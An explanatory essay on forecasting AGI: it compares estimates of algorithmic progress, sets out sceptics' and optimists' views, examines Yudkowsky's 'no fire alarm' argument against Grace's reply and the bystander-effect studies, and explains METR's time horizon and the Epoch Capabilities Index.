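The narrow ranges at the top do not make those estimates more reliable. Patel and Han's range covers the noise in their own experiments, and the range for Gundlach and colleagues comes only from changing the slopes. The higher estimates rest on observations of models that companies happened to release, and such observations can be misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison would imply a saving of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. The 2024 estimate assumed, as the Epoch AI article concedes, that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could make the rate as much as nine times slower.

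An estimate can also be high because it measures something other than progress at the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability, but it does little to help the leading company build something more capable than its best model.

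Better training text has been a large part of recent progress. Patel and Han found that switching from 2019 data to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 model design to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of about 15, far less than the 44 expected if the two savings multiplied. This is consistent with the finding that the transformer mattered most, because the period they studied began after its invention. They also warn against concluding that six years of work on model design achieved little, since much of that work kept larger training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. This let developers use more compute, but didn't necessarily reduce the amount needed.

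Byrnes tests a similar account on GPT-2, on which OpenAI spent about $43,000 of computing time in 2019. Seven years later a small open project, nanochat, matched it on one set of tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, tuning to the hardware 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. The split is his guess, but the example shows that costs can fall very far without a new breakthrough.

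Byrnes is less convinced by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about a fourfold gain a year. At that rate, the gain over seven years would be about 16,000-fold. Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some progress twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the larger system may use them less efficiently until engineers restore the old efficiency. Their work is real, but the gain already appears in the company's larger supply of compute.

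Gundlach and colleagues raise a more basic problem with yearly rates, which is that they depend on the baseline. If developers invented nothing after the modern transformer with a mixture-of-experts design and simply trained larger versions each year, their methods would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they would not improve at all, assuming that mixture-of-experts always reduces the compute needed by a factor of two. (Forethought cites two studies that put this factor at 7 and 20 for larger runs, and in both it grows with scale.) A steady rate of "algorithmic progress" can therefore be the delayed benefit of one old invention. For someone limited to 10^16 FLOP, the decade's inventions may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than chips improved over the same period.

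The evidence suggests that a few inventions mattered far more than the rest, and that scaling multiplied their value. Without the transformer, the same spending on chips would have bought much less progress. Had compute stayed at the level of those small experiments, the transformer would have yielded only a ten- or thirtyfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues infer that future progress may also depend on finding fundamentally new designs. This is reasonable but far from certain, because it rests on only two large gains.

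### What the sceptics think is missing

Many researchers doubt that present methods will lead to AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not define "current approaches", and reasoning models were only a few months old, so some respondents may have had only larger pre-training runs in mind. The arguments of individual sceptics are more informative than the survey result.

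Several of them concern how models learn. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers and later ran the experiments with Han, describes a supply chain of firms that build and sell AI companies practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or write a financial model in Excel. A new employee picks up these skills on the job. Patel argues that if a system that could learn like a person were close, there would be no point in training them into models one by one. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), he adds that models may not have become much better at learning from few examples, and that companies may instead have mostly given them more and better examples.

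Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks models generalise much worse than people, and that this is why a model can excel at programming contests but, when asked to fix a bug in ordinary software, introduce a second bug and later bring back the first. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026.

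Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also belongs to this group, although supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The essay argued that general methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In September 2025, Sutton told Patel that language models themselves depend too heavily on human knowledge, because they learn what a person would write next. He thinks an intelligent system has to pursue goals and keep learning from the results of its actions.

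Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is closer to the middle. He said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models do not retain what they learn from one task to the next. He also criticised how reasoning models are trained, because if a model takes several wrong turns and still reaches the right answer, the reward strengthens the wrong turns too. Karpathy considers such problems difficult but solvable, and he expects researchers to keep working on today's systems rather than start afresh.

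Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text is the wrong data to start from. A four-year-old has taken in at least as much information through the eyes as a language model gets from all its text, and the child knows that a cup pushed off a table will fall. LeCun wants systems to use video and similar data to learn how the world changes, and to plan by predicting the results of their actions.

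Byrnes expects the most radical change. He points to the human brain, whose design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets without their brains being redesigned for any of these tasks, so a learning method exists that needs no library of human examples. Byrnes believes that an AI system built on such a method would need very little compute. The brain shows that this kind of learning is possible, but not how soon anyone will reproduce it. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades without agreeing on how it works. Byrnes's compute estimate is also much less certain than the existence of the method, because it depends on a theory of what the brain is calculating.

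These critics agree that something is missing, but not on what it is. Persistent memory might be added to a language model, while LeCun and Byrnes want to replace the model's foundations. Finding any one of the proposed missing pieces would not satisfy all the critics.

### Why others expect present methods to be enough

The leaders of AI companies mostly argue from past progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that deep learning worked and improved predictably with scale. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. OpenAI needs investors to believe this, which is a reason for caution, but Altman also sees the company's results before outsiders do.

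People have sometimes wrongly suspected that a new method was necessary, as they did about GPT-3's design and the Word in Context test. Someone who has seen this happen several times may reasonably discount the next claim of a fundamental limit.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' scores on their combined scale rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also related the scale to time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the trend continued, models would handle tasks of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But they based the conversion on models that could manage tasks of a few hours at most, so it may fail for projects lasting months.

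The trend already includes inventions. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and every model that later set a new record in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model. Extending the trend in a straight line therefore assumes that researchers will keep finding new methods at about the old rate. Ho and colleagues' analysis finds that yearly progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in April 2024, some months before o1, so reasoning models may not be the whole explanation. However, the same procedure wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

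Amodei includes invention in his account. He describes companies regularly finding improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and very occasionally tenfold. On this view, a laboratory doesn't need a single great idea, because its ordinary research will produce enough smaller ones. Amodei and Karpathy could therefore both expect progress on memory, for instance, and differ mainly on how long it will take. Byrnes disagrees with them about more than timing, since he thinks no number of improvements to language models will be enough.

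One answer to the complaint about learning is that a company can train a model once and copy it millions of times, whereas each person has to learn a trade separately. Even a very inefficient way of learning may therefore be good enough if the examples cover enough of the work people do. Examples are harder to get for work that nobody has recorded or that changes faster than companies can build practice environments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that collecting examples of every job could take years or decades. Its author doubts that a shortage of data would be severe enough to stop very rapid progress, but accepts that it would slow progress down. Part of the disagreement depends on whether AI systems can take over the research.

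### What the results of 2026 changed

Two benchmarks have since tested the sceptics' view more rigorously. One is ARC-AGI-3, whose environments are unfamiliar, so a developer can't simply train a model on the exact tasks. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% at launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard software.

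FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. That December, Ho and colleagues still estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models, though they warned that their method probably exaggerated the difficulty of new tests. By September 2026, Astra had solved 97.6% of the problems and Epoch AI had declared the test saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had since replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but the correction is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise.

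These results are strong evidence against the view that language-based systems could not do advanced mathematics or cope with an unfamiliar puzzle, but weaker evidence against Patel's argument. Mathematics suits the current method of training unusually well, because a program can often check the answer and reward the model. The ARC-AGI-3 result is stronger evidence against his argument, because the agent has to find out how each environment works. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games, which would be another case of supplying more examples.

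Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter that preserved its reasoning. Someone who shares Karpathy's concern could take this as confirmation that memory was a serious weakness, while someone on Amodei's side could answer that engineers largely removed the weakness on this test with ordinary software. The result doesn't show whether the same approach would work for a job that lasts a year.

Prominent sceptics have not changed their minds. In September 2026, LeCun repeated in the French magazine Alliancy that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the technology, disputed that Astra was AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that it is. LeCun's and Byrnes's objections never depended on a benchmark score, so it would be unfair to accuse them of moving the goalposts. Byrnes says, for example, that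 language models will never found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath tests anything like that.

It is also unclear whether Astra is a success for present methods. Leading companies publish few details of how they train their models, and outsiders could not tell from the scores whether OpenAI mainly used more compute and better data or found a new way for models to learn. The first would support those who expect known methods to be enough, and the second would support those who said a new one was needed.

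## The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected disputes like the one over Astra. In October 2017, he argued that people would keep disagreeing about how near AGI was until somebody built it. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, answered people who considered it too early to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He thought they were waiting for some unspecified event to show that AGI was near, and that no such event would come.

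In *Beyond fire alarms*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts argues that people seldom wait for an alarm and often ignore the ones they hear. She agrees with him that AI is dangerous, but they disagree about how groups come to act on a danger they are unsure of. The answer affects how much a government can expect from a warning.

### Alarms, smoke and warning shots

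In this debate, a fire alarm is a signal that makes it common knowledge that AGI or superintelligence is near and that it is acceptable to act on that knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a manager privately tells each of ten employees that the firm is closing, all ten know, but none knows that the others do. If she announces it at a staff meeting, it becomes common knowledge, and they can start to discuss what to do.

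Smoke is evidence that superintelligence is near, but a reasonable person can still dispute it. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger. In an office, a burning smell in the corridor is smoke, a wastepaper fire that someone puts out is a warning shot, and the siren that sends everyone to the car park is an alarm.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was smoke, because people could argue about what its win implied for AGI. If a badly tested AI system shut down a hospital's computers, that would be a warning shot, but it would be little evidence that superintelligence was near, since quite a weak system could do the same damage. There is no agreed example of a fire alarm for AI, and Yudkowsky thinks there never will be.

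### How Yudkowsky's argument works

Yudkowsky starts by arguing that smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm. He could not remember any alarm in his life that had meant a real fire. Yet people who would sit through the smoke get up for the alarm. He thinks they ignore the smoke because they are afraid of looking foolish, and the alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. He says people mistake this fear for doubt about whether there is a fire.

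He suggests a test for the same mistake about AI. Suppose a person thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and feels this is too uncertain to act on. She then imagines that everyone else gives the same figure and agrees on the right policy. If acting now feels much easier, the probability was not what made her hesitate.

Yudkowsky next argues that every sign short of AGI will be open to dispute. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. He thinks this is typical, because the first impressive feats machines achieve tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. He took AlphaGo more seriously, since its methods were more general. But he would have needed records from a thousand planets like Earth to know whether such a win usually comes ten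 years before AGI.

Two sensible people can disagree about such a sign because they had different views of how likely it was. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. She thinks a computer was 90% likely to have won at Go by now if AGI is that close, and 60% likely if it isn't. After the win, her probability should rise to 27%. A colleague who thinks the win was 90% likely either way should not change his estimate. They can't tell from the match which of them started with the right percentages.

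Yudkowsky argues that the date of an invention depends on the people who know the most. Most researchers have only average knowledge of their field, so their failure to see how to build AGI is weak evidence about when the leading project will build it. He adds that even inventors can fail to foresee their own success. Two years before he achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years away, and three years before Enrico Fermi produced a nuclear chain reaction, he doubted that one was possible. Outsiders had little chance of doing better, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

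Yudkowsky also says that researchers can't infer much about timing from how hard their work feels. Companies pay AI researchers to do what is barely possible, so the work will feel hard until superintelligence arrives, even as the tools improve. He asked on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five.

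He also describes a conference at which a panel of prominent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. There was a silence, and eventually two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60%. Within a few months a paper reported up to 70%, so the prediction had not failed. Yudkowsky cared more about the silence, because he thought people who were confident that AGI was decades away should have been able to name plenty of smaller feats that wouldn't be achieved within two years.

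His other evidence is a survey of 352 AI researchers that Grace had led. One group estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked almost the same question about every occupation, gave 121 years. Yudkowsky concludes that people were producing numbers without a model behind them. He is probably partly right, but the second group had first answered questions about several particular occupations, and may have wanted their date for all occupations to be well after those dates.

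The last step in the argument is that waiting for a signal means waiting too long. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky adds that a society that can ignore a thirty-year warning will probably also mishandle a five-year one, which he calls the law of continued failure. By this law, a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become careful after thieves publish a hundred million of them. As a fundraiser, he had seen that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later.

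### The Wright and Fermi stories

The story about Wilbur Wright is well sourced. He told it himself in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, saying that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, and that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He was recalling a remark from seven years earlier, made after a discouraging season of glider tests. The brothers then made their own measurements in a wind tunnel, and by the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control. That glider was a sign of powered flight about a year before it happened, although very few people were in a position to notice it.

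Yudkowsky's version of the Fermi story is less accurate. The story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection of a conversation in early 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission. Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said 10%. Yudkowsky turns this into 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which makes Fermi sound more dismissive than he was. Experiments soon showed that fission releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs, and Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942.

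Two smaller claims are also shaky. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi later estimated that useful nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits that he didn't keep the citation. He also says that Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atomic fission as "moonshine" in 1933. Rutherford did use the word to describe energy from atoms, but he can't have meant fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938.

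Even after these corrections, the stories show that a leading expert can be wrong by decades about something he is about to achieve. They don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose inventions that arrived sooner than expected. Physicists have been predicting commercial fusion power for decades, and it still has not arrived. The Fermi story even counts a little against Yudkowsky, because some scientists acted before the evidence was conclusive. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it is a chance of dying, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible.

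### Three separate claims

Yudkowsky's essay makes three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. The first is that no evidence short of AGI itself will prove that AGI is near. The second is that nothing will make its nearness common knowledge and make it socially acceptable to act. The third is that people should start work now.

The claim about common knowledge does not follow from the claim about evidence, as his own account of alarms shows. A ringing alarm is poor evidence of fire, but on his account it still empties the building. Likewise, even if every sign of AGI were disputable, one of them could still get people to act together. To rule this out, he needs a further premise, that people will not agree beforehand on what any disputable sign means.

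The advice to start now does not depend on there being no alarm. In Russell's example, everyone knows about the aliens and when they will land, and it is still right to prepare at once. Someone could also agree that there will be no alarm and still think nothing useful can be done yet. Yudkowsky was recommending research, which mostly burdens the people who choose to do it. A law that restricts companies places burdens on others, so it needs a stronger justification.

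### What happened in the smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's account of alarms draws on an experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968). The researchers fed white smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% did.

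In the most informative condition, Latané and Darley put three ordinary students in the room together, with no actors. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had behaved as students did when alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

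It is less clear why the students stayed. Those who did nothing told the researchers afterwards that they had not thought the smoke came from a fire. They suggested steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They also said they had paid little attention to the others. Latané and Darley thought that seeing other people stay calm had changed how the students interpreted the smoke, while Yudkowsky thinks the students were hiding their fear.

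The two explanations have different implications for AI. If many researchers privately believe that AGI is near but keep quiet, making this common knowledge could lead them all to speak up at once. If their colleagues' calm has convinced them that nothing is wrong, they have no hidden belief to reveal and need better evidence. The interviews fit the second explanation better, although people do not always know, or admit, why they did nothing.

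A companion study, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), suggests that people are also slow to act because they feel less responsible when others could respond. Students overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room, and those who believed that others could hear it too were slower to get help, even though nobody could see what they did. An alarm would not necessarily fix this, because ten governments could all know that superintelligence was near, and know that the others knew, while each waited for another to move first.

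Later research supports the general finding. A 1981 review that Latané co-wrote found that people helped more often alone than in company in 48 of 56 comparisons, according to *Bystander Effect*, a page from FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research. In some dangerous emergencies, however, researchers have found that people were no less likely to help when others were present.

People can also easily confuse one bystander's chance of helping with the victim's chance of getting help. Suppose a person alone helps 75% of the time, and each person in a group of three helps only 40% of the time. If they act independently, the victim still gets help 78% of the time. A re-analysis by Stalder (2008) found that a victim can be better off with a group. The smoke experiment is a stronger result because the group as a whole did worse than one person alone.

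### People often ignore real alarms

If alarms worked as Yudkowsky describes, people who heard one would leave. Grace found a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added an alarm. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while the person sitting among actors stayed in the room. The professor in charge told her the experiment was genuine, but he never wrote it up. She also describes a 1979 fire in a Manchester Woolworths that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals, although Grace is unsure how far this explains the deaths.

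Better-documented experiments suggest the same thing. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes an experiment in which researchers stopped a bus in a tunnel and surrounded it with artificial smoke. The passengers had been told to expect an evacuation exercise, but not what it would involve. They talked about the smoke and stayed in their seats. When a siren sounded after 13 seconds, they became alarmed but still did not get up. The first nine left at 27 seconds, after a recorded voice had told them to go to the nearest exit, and the next few stood up 23 seconds later.

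The *Human Behaviour in Fires Summary Report* (2023), from Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council, concludes that the time people take to react to an alarm is at least as important as the time they need to reach an exit. Likewise, a clear warning about AI would not be enough if governments then used up the remaining time deciding how to respond.

Other people influence this decision even after an alarm has sounded. *Social influence during the initial phase of a fire evacuation* (Nilsson and Johansson, 2009), which analysed unannounced evacuations of a cinema, suggests that people influence each other more when the alarm is unclear. A review, *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, adds that seeing other people stay put can make a danger seem smaller. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* reports an experiment with a fire alarm in which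 a bystander could make people either more or less likely to leave.

These studies support Yudkowsky's view of groups better than his view of alarms. Grace also has a logical objection to his account. An alarm makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable only if everyone is sure that everyone else takes it that way. But most people have seen others ignore an alarm. If alarms sometimes fail to make leaving acceptable, people can't be sure that a particular alarm has succeeded, so alarms can rarely produce common knowledge in the strict sense. Yudkowsky could answer that people only need to be fairly confident about how others take the alarm. That seems reasonable, but it would make being a fire alarm a matter of degree, as Grace thinks it is.

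She lists many other ways an alarm might help. It wakes people who are asleep and makes an unbearable noise. It also gives a worried person something to point to besides their own judgement, and in a school or a dormitory it means someone in authority will be angry with anyone who stays. Most of these can help a little even if nothing becomes common knowledge. For example, someone worried about AI can already cite a survey or a striking new model, which is less embarrassing than citing a feeling.

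### Concern can grow without an alarm

Grace thinks that people usually respond to danger gradually, and that embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell burning, another person agrees, somebody goes to look, and the group becomes more worried or less worried depending on what they find.

Suppose ten colleagues differ in how many others must say they are worried before they will say so themselves. One will speak up alone, another once one person has spoken, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger. If the one who would speak alone is away, the other nine stay silent. So a few people who speak early can matter a great deal, and a silent group may contain many people who would speak if a few others did.

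The ozone layer is one of Grace's examples. Small groups of scientists became concerned that CFCs, chemicals common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying it. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported their concern, and several countries then introduced bans. She compares this to one person who smells smoke, goes looking and comes back with news of a fire. But the worldwide treaty to limit CFCs came only in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. That discovery was more like an alarm, so her account works better for the first bans than for the treaty.

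Her other main example is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, a few researchers began to worry about particular experiments. The concern spread even though there had been no disaster and there was no proof that one was coming. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to do such work safely, although some of their colleagues opposed the idea to the end.

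These examples show that an alarm isn't necessary, but Grace chose cases that ended in precautions, much as Yudkowsky chose inventions that came early. The researchers at Asilomar could also stop their own experiments, while an AI company that stops may lose customers and investors to a competitor. And gradual concern only helps if it grows faster than the danger. Grace comes closer to Yudkowsky's view in a footnote than in the rest of her reply, saying that she expects coordinated action on AI to come later than she would like and suspects it will be too late.

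### Alarms are built

Grace's strongest argument is that fire alarms are human inventions rather than natural events. Somebody decided how much smoke should set one off, installed a siren and taught people to go outside when they heard it. She suspects that if people had simply found an object that made a noise near fires, they would not leave so quickly. An alarm gets its meaning from a decision that people make in advance, whereas Yudkowsky looked for an AI development so striking that its meaning would be obvious.

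Deciding early also avoids much of the embarrassment. If a dean requires students to leave a dormitory whenever the alarm rings, she doesn't look frightened, because she wrote the rule on an ordinary day, and neither do the students, because they are only obeying it. Grace suggests something similar for AI. Researchers would choose measurable benchmarks, get respected institutions to agree on what each result would mean and which precautions should follow, and then publish how close current systems are to reaching them. A company could also have the equivalent of a fire warden, with the authority to halt a project.

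An alarm built for AI may not detect danger well. Grace concedes that if a university ordered its researchers to drop everything and work on AI risk, it would not necessarily choose the right moment. False alarms can also make people take later alarms less seriously. Grace once had to leave an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she was hardly worried about fire. People would probably react the same way to an AI alarm that kept going off for harmless systems, and one that missed a new kind of system might falsely reassure them.

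Yudkowsky had anticipated some of this, noting that nobody had described a convincing alarm for AGI, worked out how much time it would leave, and said which projects should wait for it. If someone did, he expected the next person to propose something completely different. He could add that institutions able to agree on an alarm would already be taking the danger seriously.

But people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on a procedure. Suppose one official expects it in three years and another in thirty. Both could accept a rule that if a model completes a particular set of dangerous tasks, its developer must hold it back until outside experts have examined it. The official who expects a long wait may even find the rule easier to accept, since she doesn't think it will apply for decades. Legislators have already written thresholds into law, though a threshold is useful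 only if it measures the right thing.

### What survives of the argument

The claim that there will be no conclusive evidence holds up fairly well. Grace says she is agnostic about whether an alarm for AGI will come, and in all her historical examples, people acted on evidence that others disputed. There is still no agreed way to translate any test result into a number of years until AGI.

The claim about common knowledge is plausible only in a weaker form, that no technical achievement will by itself make everyone agree that AGI is near and that it is time to act. Even if that is true, institutions might still agree beforehand on how to respond to such an achievement. When Yudkowsky says flatly that there will be no alarm, he is in effect predicting that they won't. He may be right, but his examples of inventors who misjudged their own work are not evidence for this prediction.

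Whether to act now depends on how likely the danger is, how long preparation takes and what it costs. The lack of an alarm is not a sufficient reason by itself, since there is no alarm for an invasion from space either. Even a modest chance of early AGI is a good reason to begin cheap work that takes years, such as alignment research or training people who could test AI systems. Grace advises continuing to judge the evidence as it comes in, and correcting for the likelihood that everyone, including oneself, is a little too relaxed.

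### If scaling is enough

Yudkowsky assumes that AGI needs insights nobody has had yet, and that nobody knows how many. He writes that after the next breakthrough, people still won't know how many more they need. He therefore expects the date of AGI to remain uncertain until very near its arrival.

A simple example shows how well this assumption supports his argument. Suppose one insight is missing, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone will find it. The average wait is 20 years, and it is still 20 years after a decade without success, or just before the year of the discovery. Forecasters can therefore reason correctly and still get no warning. If an unknown number of insights are missing, finding one does not show how much time is left.

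Suppose instead that known methods are enough, and that effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume. If everyone knew that AGI needed a thousand times the effective compute of today's models, they could count down from three years. Even a rough range would help. If the requirement lies between a thousand and a billion times today's level, with each tenfold step equally likely, AGI will arrive between three and nine years from now. The chance of it arriving in the fourth year is one in six. If it doesn't, the chance for the next year is one in five, then one in four, and it keeps rising until AGI arrives.

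So under scaling the warning gets stronger over time, and Yudkowsky's claim that the uncertainty will stay much the same no longer holds. But people could still dispute the warning. In half of the possible cases in this example, AGI arrives in a year for which the forecast had given it a chance of 25% or less. The range would also be controversial, since nobody has established how much compute AGI needs.

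Scaling would also weaken the argument from peak knowledge. Outsiders who know the method and can see the data centres have a reasonable idea of what the leading company is attempting, although the company still sees the finished model first. Scaling would change the argument about researchers' sense of difficulty too. Yudkowsky lists signs that leading researchers say would convince them that AGI was imminent, including seeing for themselves how to build it with current tools. Sam Altman has already claimed that OpenAI can see how to do this, but the sceptics did not accept his claim.

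As their reaction illustrates, a countdown only persuades people who already believe that scaling is enough. Even if it is enough, someone who suspects that a vital piece is missing can reasonably expect the same rising curve to level off before AGI. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends only on people being unsure whether insights are missing, and that uncertainty could last until a scaled-up system reaches AGI.

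Yudkowsky says there will be no fire alarm "that is not an actual running AGI", so he would accept a running AGI as an alarm. That is obviously too late for AGI itself, but it may not be too late for superintelligence, because the arrival of AGI could give governments warning of what might come next. They would first have to agree that AGI had arrived, and they would need enough time to act before superintelligence followed. There might be very little time if AGI systems could quickly take over the work of improving AI.

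## What warning gradual scaling would give

Estimating how far away superintelligence is requires a measure of progress. Training compute is a poor one, because nobody knows how much superintelligence would require and new methods keep changing the amount. Forecasters therefore mostly track what models can do. Two of the most widely used measures are the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Both have risen fairly steadily for years. If gradual progress gives useful warning, that warning should be visible in these two measures.

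### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. For most of them, it pays skilled people to attempt the task and uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

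P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance is 50%.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a horizon of about four hours at 80% success. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, k is 1. The curve then predicts a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task, 20% on a 64-hour task and 9% on a 167-hour task, which is about a month of full-time work.

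The horizon is easy to misread. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would take, and a model usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR also times people who are new to the work, so an employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

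*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023 and that GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November with a set of longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 110 days. Both figures are second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the technology publication The Information.

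### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years at most. Weak models all score close to zero on it, and strong ones all score close to 100%. The index joins many benchmarks into one scale, using a method that Ho and colleagues developed with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

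score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores.

On the researchers' original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts a score of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 4 and the same slope, it predicts about 1% and 6%, so this test hardly separates them but will be useful for their successors. Results from models that have taken both tests put the two on the same scale, so we can compare systems that never took the same test.

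The published index uses larger numbers. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, at 167. Epoch AI estimates the recent trend at 14 points a year. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian outlet iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

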